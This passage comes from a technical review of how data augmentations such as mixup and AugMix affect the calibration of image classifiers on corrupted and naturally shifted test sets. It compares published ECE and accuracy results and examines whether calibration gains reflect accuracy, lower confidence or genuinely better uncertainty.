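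| Mixup | 53.38 | 12.43 | 65.81 | 17% |
| AugMix | 59.87 | 16.14 | 76.01 | 46% |

Mixup's share hardly changes, while AugMix's falls to just under half. Mixup also has a lower ECE than AugMix here, although it makes more mistakes.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has 200 categories, AugMix lowered accuracy from 24.27% to 14.51%, yet ECE improved from 25.83% to 22.55% because the network's confidence fell by more than its accuracy. The training run may have gone wrong, since AugMix raised accuracy by 11.5 points on TinyImageNet corruptions in experiments by Siedel and colleagues. Even so, the result is an example of ECE improving while accuracy falls sharply.

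### How closely the two errors are related

The best evidence that calibration follows accuracy comes from Minderer and colleagues' *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They plotted ECE against classification error for each corruption and severity in ImageNet-C separately, using models from several families, where a family is a set of related designs in different sizes. The correlation was strong and positive in every family. For some families, a simple power law fitted well:

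$$ECE = a \times (\text{classification error})^k$$

With $k = 1.5$, for instance, doubling the classification error would multiply ECE by about 2.8.

Minderer and colleagues expected some correlation between classification error and calibration error, because random noise in a model's predictions would raise both. But model families differed consistently, and the constants $a$ and $k$ capture these differences. ECE rose more slowly with corruption severity for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, than for the other families. Two families with the same classification error can therefore have quite different calibration errors.

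Most of the variation behind this correlation comes from testing the same models on easier and harder images. An augmentation changes the network itself, including how confident it is, so the correlation doesn't show that raising accuracy through augmentation will improve calibration by a corresponding amount.

Measurement error can add to the correlation. With few predictions in a bin, the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and both ECE and RMS error count the difference as miscalibration. Minderer and colleagues show that this bias depends on accuracy. With bins of 100 predictions, the size Hendrycks and colleagues used for AugMix, chance alone produces a typical gap of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or 4.6 points, for a perfectly calibrated network that is right 70% of the time, and 2.2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate network therefore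 looks better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated.

In one comparison of related models on clean ImageNet images, changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between accuracy and ECE. The bias should be smaller in Zhang and colleagues' figures because they divided 10,000 images per corrupted set into only 15 bins.

### Better calibration at almost the same accuracy

If calibration gains merely followed accuracy gains, networks with the same accuracy should be about equally well calibrated. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, is a clear counterexample. The table lists Hendrycks and colleagues' average classification error and RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10-C for each network.

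| Network | Error, standard | Error, adversarial | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.8% | 28.1% | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 27.6% | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| WideResNet | 26.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 27.0% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Average | 29.0% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 11.9% |

On WideResNet, classification error fell by less than one point and calibration error by 17. On average, classification error fell by 1.8 points and calibration error by 11.1. Even if each point of accuracy gained had removed a point of calibration error, accuracy would explain only about a sixth of the average calibration gain. Adversarial training was also better calibrated than AutoAugment, although AutoAugment made slightly fewer mistakes.

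However, the standard and adversarially trained networks have similar accuracy only when averaged over the corruptions. On clean images, adversarial training more than tripled classification error and raised calibration error from 5.7% to 11.0%, almost the same as the adversarially trained network's calibration error on corrupted images. This looks more like low confidence on all images, or at least on many clean ones, than a response to corruption.

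Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, provide a comparison with more closely matched accuracy. In a classifier, the direction of an image's feature vector largely decides the category, while the vector's length scales all the raw scores up or down, as a temperature does. They found that ordinary training makes these vectors longer for both clean and noisy images, which keeps confidence high even when noise reduces accuracy. Their method separates a fixed part of the length from a part that varies with the image, then adjusts the fixed part on held-out clean images.

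With ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 76.3% with ordinary training and 76.2% with the new method, but ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.057. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.039 to 0.033, presumably because it also depends on accuracy, which barely changed. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Tian and colleagues tuned it on held-out data but did not tune the ordinary network's confidence in the same way.

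Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C also show that calibration under corruption can improve without a gain in accuracy. Besides label smoothing, four methods that change the training loss lowered ECE while slightly reducing accuracy. FGR also had a lower ECE than AugMix, although its accuracy was more than seven points lower. However, methods that improve calibration without improving accuracy may do little more than lower confidence.

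### What happens when the augmentations overlap with the test

*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) changed the list of operations in AugMix and measured both classification error and calibration error. One variant restored four of the overlapping operations that AugMix leaves out: brightness, color, contrast and sharpness. Others used wave patterns, which are regular stripes laid over the image. The paper reports RMS calibration error and averages its results over four training runs of WideResNet.

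| Operations | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C calibration error | CIFAR-100-C error | CIFAR-100-C calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 23.6% | 53.6% | 33.7% |
| Waves | 18.1% | 16.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| Geometric | 15.2% | 12.2% | 42.0% | 21.3% |
| Geometric and waves | 11.6% | 9.8% | 38.6% | 18.0% |
| Original AugMix | 10.9% | 7.6% | 36.3% | 13.8% |
| AugMix and overlapping operations | 10.9% | 8.4% | 35.5% | 14.5% |
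| AugMix and waves | 9.9% | 6.7% | 34.8% | 12.1% |

Within this group of similar methods, nearly every change that lowers classification error also lowers calibration error. The exception is the variant with overlapping operations. On CIFAR-10-C, it left classification error unchanged and made calibration slightly worse. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered classification error by 0.8 points but raised calibration error by 0.7. Calibration also got slightly worse on clean images from both datasets.

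This result is surprising because one would expect overlap to inflate a method's scores. The differences are small, and Soklaski and colleagues don't report how much they vary between runs. Only brightness and contrast are among the 15 test corruptions, and brightness causes few mistakes, so there was little accuracy to gain. Calibration may have worsened because extra training on altered images made the network more confident but not more accurate.

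The names of augmentations and test corruptions are also a poor guide to how similar they are, as Mintun and colleagues argued. The wave patterns aren't among the test corruptions either, but like noise, they add a pattern to the whole image. Adding them to AugMix cut classification error by more than ten points on some of the most severe noise and digital corruptions. Some of that variant's accuracy gain, and the calibration gain that came with it, may therefore depend on the wave patterns' resemblance to the test corruptions.

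### What the overlap objection implies for calibration

If a method is more accurate on CIFAR-10-C partly because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions, then the part of its ECE reduction that comes from higher accuracy is also partly due to that resemblance. On corruptions that don't resemble the augmentations, that part of the calibration gain should shrink along with the accuracy gain.

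This gives a rough prediction for C-bar, the test sets of dissimilar corruptions. Let $s$ be the share of the calibration gain that comes from accuracy, $R_{acc}$ the retained share of the accuracy gain, and $R_{conf}$ the corresponding share for the reduction in confidence. If the baseline is about equally accurate and confident on both benchmarks, then

$$R_{cal} = s\,R_{acc} + (1-s)\,R_{conf}$$

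For AugMix on CIFAR-10, $s$ is about 0.68, and the PixMix experiments gave an $R_{acc}$ of 71%. If the whole reduction in confidence carried over, AugMix would keep 0.68 × 71% + 0.32 × 100%, or about 80% of its calibration gain. The same calculation gives about 97% for mixup. The PixMix experiments found 74% for AugMix and 108% for mixup. This is only a loose check, because those experiments used different networks and RMS error instead of ECE, but the formula correctly predicts that AugMix loses more than mixup.

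The prediction is worse for CIFAR-100, where it gives about 88% for AugMix but the measured figure was 68%. Accuracy alone doesn't explain that loss. AugMix's reduction in confidence may also depend partly on how familiar the corruptions are, though the difference between the experiments could be responsible. We therefore can't assume that the confidence part of a gain is unaffected by overlap.

A calibration gain that comes from a genuine accuracy gain is still valuable. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can reject a prediction for a fixed penalty, for example by passing a medical image to a doctor. They compared two models on clean ImageNet images, one with a classification error 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at rejection rates of up to 70%. The results could differ with other penalties, but a small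 calibration advantage evidently doesn't make up for many extra mistakes.

### Separating accuracy from confidence

The simplest control is to compare networks at equal accuracy. Researchers can plot calibration error against classification error for every corruption and severity, as Minderer and colleagues did, and see whether one method's curve lies below another's. A network trained with AugMix might have the same error rate on a severe corruption as a standard network has on a mild one. This control is imperfect because it compares the networks on differently corrupted images, but it prevents higher accuracy alone from being mistaken for better calibration.

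Another way to control for accuracy is to fit a line that predicts calibration from classification error, then compare how far each method falls from it. Minderer and colleagues did this for the Brier score and for likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true labels. In Hendrycks and colleagues' average results for seven methods on CIFAR-10-C, classification error and RMS calibration error have a correlation of 0.80. If we fit a line to these results, calibration error is 5.7 points lower than predicted for adversarial training and 3.4 points lower for mixup, but 1.8 points higher for AugMix and 4.1 points higher for standard training.

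So AugMix's calibration error is roughly as low as its accuracy would predict, while mixup's is lower than predicted. But the line is fitted to only seven methods, and AugMix is so much more accurate than the others that it largely determines the line. A line fitted to the other six would predict a negative calibration error for AugMix, which is impossible. Regression can adjust for small differences in accuracy, but not reliably for one this large.

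*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), a study of question-answering models, instead proposes MacroCE, which averages the error in confidence separately for right and wrong answers and gives the two averages equal weight. When the share of right answers in the test set changed from 10% to 90%, or the reverse, ECE changed a lot but MacroCE stayed stable. But MacroCE doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is off by 0.2 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, so its MacroCE is 0.5.

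Decomposing the Brier score is more informative. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues use considers only whether the top answer is right. If $c$ is the confidence and $a(c)$ is the accuracy at that confidence, then

$$Brier = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c)-c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Miscalibration is the square of the RMS calibration error. Refinement is the uncertainty that would remain even if the network were perfectly calibrated, so lower is better. It falls when the network makes fewer mistakes (provided it is right more than half the time) or when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

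The next table compares four hypothetical networks. The first three each assign a single confidence level to all images. The fourth assigns 95% confidence to the easier half of the images, where it is right 90% of the time, and 75% to the harder half, where it is right 60% of the time.

| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Miscalibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
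| Baseline | 75% | 95% | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| More accurate | 85% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.1275 | 0.1375 |
| Less confident on every image | 75% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.1875 | 0.1975 |
| Less confident on harder images | 75% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.1650 | 0.1775 |

The last three networks all have half the baseline's ECE, but their refinement differs. Refinement is unchanged in the network that merely lowered its confidence everywhere, and better in the one that lowered it more where it was more often wrong. Reporting accuracy alongside refinement therefore lets readers distinguish all three kinds of improvement.

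Estimating these parts from real predictions also requires care, because $a(c)$ is unknown. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by training a second model to correct the classifier's probabilities, then measuring how much the correction lowers the loss on held-out predictions. When the loss is the Brier score, the reduction estimates miscalibration and the remaining loss estimates refinement. On average, this estimate of miscalibration is never too high, whereas binned ECE tends to be. The method can also split the absolute calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which would test the assumption behind the estimates for mixup and AugMix.

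Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and several versions of ECE for their corruption tests, but no Brier score. Their results suggest that mixup is closer to the two less confident networks in the table than to the more accurate one. The results can't show whether mixup lowers confidence on every image or mainly on those the network is likely to get wrong.

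## Does mixup improve uncertainty or only lower confidence?

Most of mixup's training labels split the probability between two categories, which pushes the network towards lower confidence on all images. It is harder to establish whether mixup also makes confidence more informative by lowering it most on the images the network is likely to get wrong.

### How blended labels limit confidence

With an ordinary label, more confidence in the labeled class always lowers the loss, but with a blended label the loss rises once confidence passes a certain point. The softmax function turns a difference of $d$ between two raw scores into a ratio of $e^d$ between their probabilities, so for a blend labeled 70% frog and 30% truck, the loss is lowest when the frog score exceeds the truck score by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute much of mixup's effect on calibration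 to this limit on the top score.

The strength of the limit depends on $\alpha$. If the two photographs show different categories, the larger share of the label averages 75% with $\alpha = 1$ and about 87% with $\alpha = 0.3$.

Mixup's lower confidence probably carries over to clean photographs, even though their labels are still 100%, because many blends are almost unblended. In a blend of 95% frog and 5% truck, the truck is barely visible. A network that can't distinguish this blend from a clean frog gets the lowest loss by predicting the average of their labels, which is below 100% frog. A separate problem with strong blending is manifold intrusion, in which a blend happens to look like a real photograph but has a different label from it.

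### Why lower confidence looks like better calibration

Suppose a network is slightly overconfident on clean images and very overconfident on corrupted ones. If we lower its confidence by ten points on every image, its accuracy doesn't change.

| Test images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 98% | 3 | 88% | 7 |
| Corrupted | 75% | 95% | 20 | 85% | 10 |

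The calibration gap halves on corrupted images and more than doubles on clean ones. The network has learned nothing about corruption, and the same change would help on any test where the network was overconfident enough. The training images wouldn't have to resemble the test corruptions, which would explain why mixup kept all of its calibration gain on CIFAR-10-C-bar.

The results of Hendrycks and colleagues show the same pattern. The table gives RMS calibration error.

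| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, mixup | CIFAR-10-C, standard | CIFAR-10-C, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 5.4% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| DenseNet | 7.5% | 15.6% | 26.7% | 12.9% |
| WideResNet | 6.8% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 11.1% |
| ResNeXt | 3.0% | 13.5% | 16.4% | 11.7% |
| Average | 5.7% | 13.9% | 23.0% | 11.4% |

All four mixup networks were worse calibrated on clean images than on corrupted ones. Their calibration errors on clean images almost certainly come from underconfidence, because the networks were right about 95% of the time and their average confidence could exceed their accuracy by only about five points. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, confirmed this underconfidence on clean CIFAR-100 images, where accuracy exceeded confidence for networks trained with mixup but not for those trained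 without it.

AugMix avoids this trade-off. It also lowered the average calibration error on clean images, from 5.7% to 3.6%. CutMix lowered it to 4.2%, even though CutMix normally blends labels too, in proportion to the area each photograph covers. This is possibly because a pasted rectangle is easy to detect, so the network can distinguish blended images from ordinary ones.

### Blending images without blending labels

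Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either change could affect calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues separated the two effects by blending images as usual but giving each blend only the label of the photograph with more weight. A blend of 70% frog and 30% truck was labeled frog. Across several datasets and networks, this version did not give the calibration benefit of full mixup.

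The control is somewhat harsh because it labels a blend of 51% frog and 49% truck as certainly a frog, which may itself encourage overconfidence on ambiguous images. But label smoothing, which changes only the labels, also tended to improve calibration in the paper's main comparisons. Together, the two results are fairly strong evidence that most of the benefit comes from the labels, at least on clean images.

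The effect of $\alpha$ also fits this explanation. As Thulasidasan and colleagues increased $\alpha$, the models' overconfidence score kept falling, but ECE fell at first, was lowest with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and then rose. Stronger blending evidently kept lowering confidence after no overconfidence was left to correct.

### When there is little overconfidence to correct

If mixup mainly lowers confidence, it should harm calibration when the ordinary network is already well calibrated. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes, 2020) reports this harm on four of five datasets. The table averages the results over several networks, all tested on clean images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The networks for birds and cars were pretrained on ImageNet.

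| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, ordinary | ECE, mixup | ECE, mixup with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 11.6% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 96.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Birds | 78.5% | 79.6% | 2.4% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Cars | 86.7% | 86.7% | 2.1% | 18.1% | 2.8% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 96.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary networks were by far the worst calibrated. Maroñas and colleagues suggest that the categories in CIFAR-100 may be related in the linear way that mixup assumes. The ordinary networks' greater overconfidence on this dataset seems a simpler explanation.

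A more general objection is that mixup takes its label proportions from the blending weights, while calibration depends on how often images like a given one belong to each category. Mixup makes confidence change smoothly from one category to another, but nothing guarantees that it changes at the right rate.

Their proposed repair adds a second term to the training loss. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy over a batch of training images:

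$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{class} + \beta\,(\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy})^2$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The added term removed most of the damage (last column of the table), though mixup was still slightly or moderately worse calibrated than ordinary training on birds, cars and SVHN. The term can't correct overconfidence if the network classifies every training image correctly, because it then pushes confidence toward 100%. In such cases, Maroñas and colleagues calculate it on held-out images.

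### Mixup and AugMix after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a more direct test, because it can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence. Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their DenseNet-121 networks on clean held-out images and then measured ECE on corrupted ones.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, before | CIFAR-10-C, after | CIFAR-100-C, before | CIFAR-100-C, after |
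|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.51% | 17.16% | 41.21% | 13.31% |
| Label smoothing | 16.42% | 18.36% | 19.47% | 16.20% |
| Mixup | 14.80% | 17.81% | 12.43% | 16.32% |
| AugMix | 11.03% | 8.51% | 16.14% | 7.84% |

Before scaling, mixup had a much lower ECE than standard training on both datasets, but after scaling its ECE was slightly higher. AugMix kept a clear advantage.

Scaling made mixup worse, probably because the mixup network was underconfident on clean images. The fitted temperature would then raise its confidence on corrupted images too, where it was already too high. If we assume again that the networks were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence is their accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, scaling lowered the standard network's confidence on CIFAR-10-C from 97.6% to 91.2% and raised the mixup network's from 90.2% to 93.2%.

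After temperature scaling, AugMix's average confidence was 91.0%, almost the same as the standard network's. Its ECE was 8.7 points lower and its accuracy 8.4 points higher, so nearly all of its remaining advantage on CIFAR-10-C came from accuracy. The overlap objection therefore still applies to AugMix, even after temperature scaling.

Mixup may still be useful under corruption, since the unscaled mixup network had a lower ECE than the scaled standard network on both datasets. Someone who expects mostly damaged images might reasonably prefer a network that is too cautious on clean ones. But a higher temperature would also make the standard network more cautious, and would likewise worsen its calibration on clean images.

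The comparison also doesn't show whether mixup's confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones, because ECE doesn't measure that. Temperature scaling also depends on a well-fitted temperature. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, mixup's ECE after scaling was 16.8%, far below the standard network's 36.2%. However, scaling raised the standard network's ECE even on clean images, from 8.3% to 15.0%, so the fitted temperature was evidently poor. A standard ResNet-50 reached 14.3% on the same corrupted images after scaling.

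### Mixup in ensembles

Wen and colleagues found that combining ensembles with mixup often made calibration worse on clean images, although each method alone tends to improve calibration under corruption.

The reason lies in how an ensemble combines its members. Suppose that three networks give "frog" probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40%, with "truck" as the only alternative. The third network prefers truck, with 60% confidence, so the members' average confidence is 76.7%. The ensemble averages the probabilities and predicts frog with 70% confidence. In general,

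$$\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{j,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_k p_{j,k}$$

where $p_{j,k}$ is the probability that network $j$ gives to category $k$. An ensemble is thus never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. This helps if the members are overconfident. If mixup has already made them underconfident, the ensemble is even more so.

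Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of ensemble. The table shows results for BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing most of the weights among its four members.

| Training | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8% | 77.5% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 19.1% |
| Mixup | 6.4% | 80.0% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 59.3% | 8.8% |
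| CAMixup | 1.2% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 59.7% | 8.9% |

Confidence-adjusted mixup (CAMixup) is designed to keep mixup from adding to a network's underconfidence. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with confidence for every category on held-out images. In the next pass, it applies mixup only to the categories where the network isn't underconfident. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, while cars and ships, which are easier to recognize, received it in less than 10%.

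Applying mixup selectively restored calibration on clean images and kept almost all of mixup's benefit on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE fell by 3.2 points compared with ordinary training while accuracy rose by 3.6 points, so higher accuracy could explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE fell by 10.2 points but accuracy rose by only 5.6, which leaves 4.6 points that higher accuracy doesn't explain. That remainder is larger than the ordinary ensemble's entire ECE on clean images, so correcting the ensemble's clean calibration probably wouldn't account for it either. This is some of the better evidence that selective mixup does more than lower confidence across the board.

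CAMixup worked less well with deep ensembles, whose members are entirely separate networks. Mixup raised their ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.8% to 6.2%, and CAMixup brought it down only to 1.9%. On ImageNet, mixup barely changed BatchEnsemble's ECE, which was 2.0% with ordinary training and 2.1% with mixup. With CAMixup it was 1.5%.

AugMix does not blend labels, and Wen and colleagues found that it made ensembles underconfident only when they added mixup. Their ECE results are mostly consistent with this. With AugMix, BatchEnsemble's clean ECE was 1.0% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.8% and 2.8% with ordinary training. The exception is deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, where AugMix raised clean ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, although it lowered ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 13.8% to 6.7%.

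In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) also combined AugMix with BatchEnsemble, varying the augmentation strength across members. They left out the consistency loss and kept one image in eight unaltered. On clean held-out images, ECE fell from 1.6% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0% to 4.5% on CIFAR-100. So the harm to ensembles seems to come mainly from softened labels rather than from augmentation itself. Label smoothing also harmed ensembles in Wen and colleagues' tests, especially at high strengths.

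### Learning how confident the labels should be

AugMix keeps the label at 100% confidence even when the distorted picture is hard to recognize. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces *AutoLabel*, which instead learns how much confidence to put in the label at each level of distortion.

It sorts augmented images into groups by how far they are from the original. For AugMix, this depends on the length of the chain and the weight of the original image. After each pass through the training data, AutoLabel applies the same distortions to held-out images and measures the network's calibration on each group. It then updates the label's probability for the correct category, $\tilde{y}$:

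$$\tilde{y}_{new} = \tilde{y}_{old} - \eta \times ECE \times \text{sign}(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. If the network is overconfident on heavily distorted images with an ECE of 0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.02, a label of 1 becomes 0.996. The adjustment repeats after every pass, and the label can't fall below the network's accuracy on that group.

Qin and colleagues tested AutoLabel with a version of AugMix that uses a single chain:

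| Training | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | ImageNet-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 4.5% | 64.3% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| AugMix and label smoothing | 2.6% | 64.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| AugMix and AutoLabel | 1.8% | 65.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

AutoLabel improved calibration more than uniform label smoothing did, on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose by only 1.2 points, so most of the 6.7-point fall in ECE came from lower confidence. The improvement in calibration also grew as the corruption became more severe, as expected if the network had learned to be less confident about distorted images.

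Overlap can matter for confidence as well as accuracy, because AutoLabel sets label confidence using distorted images. The resulting drop in confidence may carry over best to corruptions that resemble those distortions. Qin and colleagues note that their operations don't overlap with the test corruptions, but they don't measure how similar the two are. Posterizing, one of their operations, resembles JPEG compression.

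They also applied AutoLabel to mixup, which gives another test of whether mixup's advantage depends on being underconfident on clean images. All these networks are WideResNets, and mixup used $\alpha = 1$.

| Training | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6% | 76.0% | 15.8% | 6.1% | 52.0% | 17.6% |
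| Mixup | 5.3% | 81.1% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 55.6% | 11.2% |
| Mixup and AutoLabel | 0.6% | 81.3% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 56.9% | 10.0% |

AutoLabel nearly eliminated the miscalibration on clean CIFAR-10 images, and mixup's advantage on CIFAR-10-C remained. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, correcting confidence on clean images removed the advantage. The results probably differ because mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about five points in the AutoLabel experiments but by only 1.4 in theirs. With AutoLabel, higher accuracy accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of mixup's reduction in ECE on the two corrupted datasets. The rest of the reduction is no larger than the ordinary network's ECE on clean images, so temperature scaling might have achieved it too.

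### The case for a real improvement

Thulasidasan and colleagues also give a reason to expect mixup to improve uncertainty estimates as well as lower confidence. A large network can memorize its training images and classify them all correctly. It can then reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Under mixup, the network almost never trains on the same blend twice, so it can't memorize the blends. Its confidence should then depend more on patterns that hold for new images.

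*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2022) supports this view with a proof that mixup improves calibration in certain simplified statistical models when the data have many dimensions, and that the benefit grows with the model's capacity. This fits the idea that mixup counteracts overconfidence in models flexible enough to overfit their training data. The proof doesn't imply that mixup helps every large network, and Maroñas and colleagues found large losses with deep networks on birds and cars, where pretraining had probably left little overconfidence to correct.

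*On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) makes the opposing case. It reports that networks trained with mixup are usually worse calibrated than ordinary ones once both have been corrected after training, for example by temperature scaling. It attributes this to the blended labels, which penalize confidence, and proposes recovering the network's outputs for the two original photographs during training so that the network can learn from their ordinary labels. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because a method can improve the confidence of an uncorrected network and still make a later correction less effective. Zhang and colleagues' results on corrupted images fit the criticism, since mixup did better than standard training before scaling and slightly worse after it.

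Mixup's effect on how images rank by confidence is evidence that it improves uncertainty. Lowering confidence equally on every image would leave the ranking unchanged, so it couldn't help a network separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But in Thulasidasan and colleagues' test, mixup made a network far better at distinguishing real photographs from pure noise, so it must have lowered confidence more on the noise than on the photographs. This was one network, and recognizing pure noise is much easier than recognizing which blurred or foggy photographs it has misclassified. Testing how well confidence separates right from wrong answers on corrupted images would be more informative than another comparison of ECE.

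## Do the gains carry over to real photographs and other natural shifts?

Almost every test so far, including C-bar, used images damaged by algorithms. In use, classifiers also have to handle natural shifts, which are differences between training and test data that arise when people collect the images. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a photograph may show a dog breed missing from the training set. There is more evidence on accuracy under natural shifts than on calibration, and much of it comes from two studies that seem to contradict each other.

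### Little transfer to most natural test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 78 models had ordinary training and 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as augmentation or adversarial training. Most of the rest were trained on much larger datasets.

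The seven natural test sets contain only unaltered images. ImageNetV2 was built with the same procedure as the original ImageNet test set. ObjectNet shows objects from varied viewpoints against varied backgrounds. Four more sets use video frames, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Better classifiers tend to do better on all of these, so Taori and colleagues control for ordinary accuracy. They fit a curve $\beta$ to the ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the natural set, $acc_2$, from accuracy on the standard one, $acc_1$. A model's effective robustness is its height above that curve:

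$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Suppose that ordinary models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 64% on the natural set, and those with 80% get 69%. A model that gets 76% on ImageNet and 67% on the natural set then has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that gets 80% and 69% has none, although it classifies more of the natural images correctly.

A method can also put a network above the curve by lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore check relative robustness too, the change in $acc_2$ compared with the same network without the method. For example, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the curve on a video test that counts a model as wrong if it misclassifies any of several neighboring frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks without adversarial training.

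On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicted natural accuracy almost perfectly, and the robustness methods hardly moved models off the curve. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data, and even they were only about 1 to 2 points above it. Taori and colleagues also correlated robustness to corruptions with effective robustness on four of the natural sets:

| Natural test set | Correlation with corruption robustness |
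|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet video frames | 0.61 |
| YouTube video frames | 0.52 |

They conclude that an average over many synthetic corruptions is at most a weak guide to natural robustness, but they don't rule out that particular corruptions predict particular shifts. For example, brightness and Gaussian blur correlated better than most with performance on the newly collected datasets, although training on either gave no substantial effective robustness there.

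### Real blur and artistic images

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced DeepAugment. One of their tests, Real Blurry Images, uses naturally blurry photographs, so its results can be compared directly with those on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C. The table gives the error rates they reported, with each model's gain over the plain ResNet-50.

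| Model | Clean error | Simulated blur | Real blur | Gain, simulated | Gain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% | | |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Pretraining on ten times more data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% | 6 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% | 7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% | 10 | 4.5 |
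| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% | 11 | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% | 20 | 7.0 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on simulated and real blur, so simulated blur is a good guide to which methods help with real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix had the best result but made slightly more mistakes on clean images than the plain network did, so higher accuracy on clean images can't explain that result.

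Simulated blur is a worse guide to how much a method helps. AugMix was 4 points better than ResNet-152 on simulated blur, but the two were nearly tied on real blur. AugMix and its combination with DeepAugment kept between a third and two fifths of their gain when tested on real blur, while the larger network and the pretrained one kept nearly two thirds. The overlap objection predicts this difference, since AugMix's overlaid, shifted copies resemble simulated motion blur and a larger network has no such advantage. But the comparison involves only a few models, and real blurry photographs may also be hard for reasons unrelated to blur.

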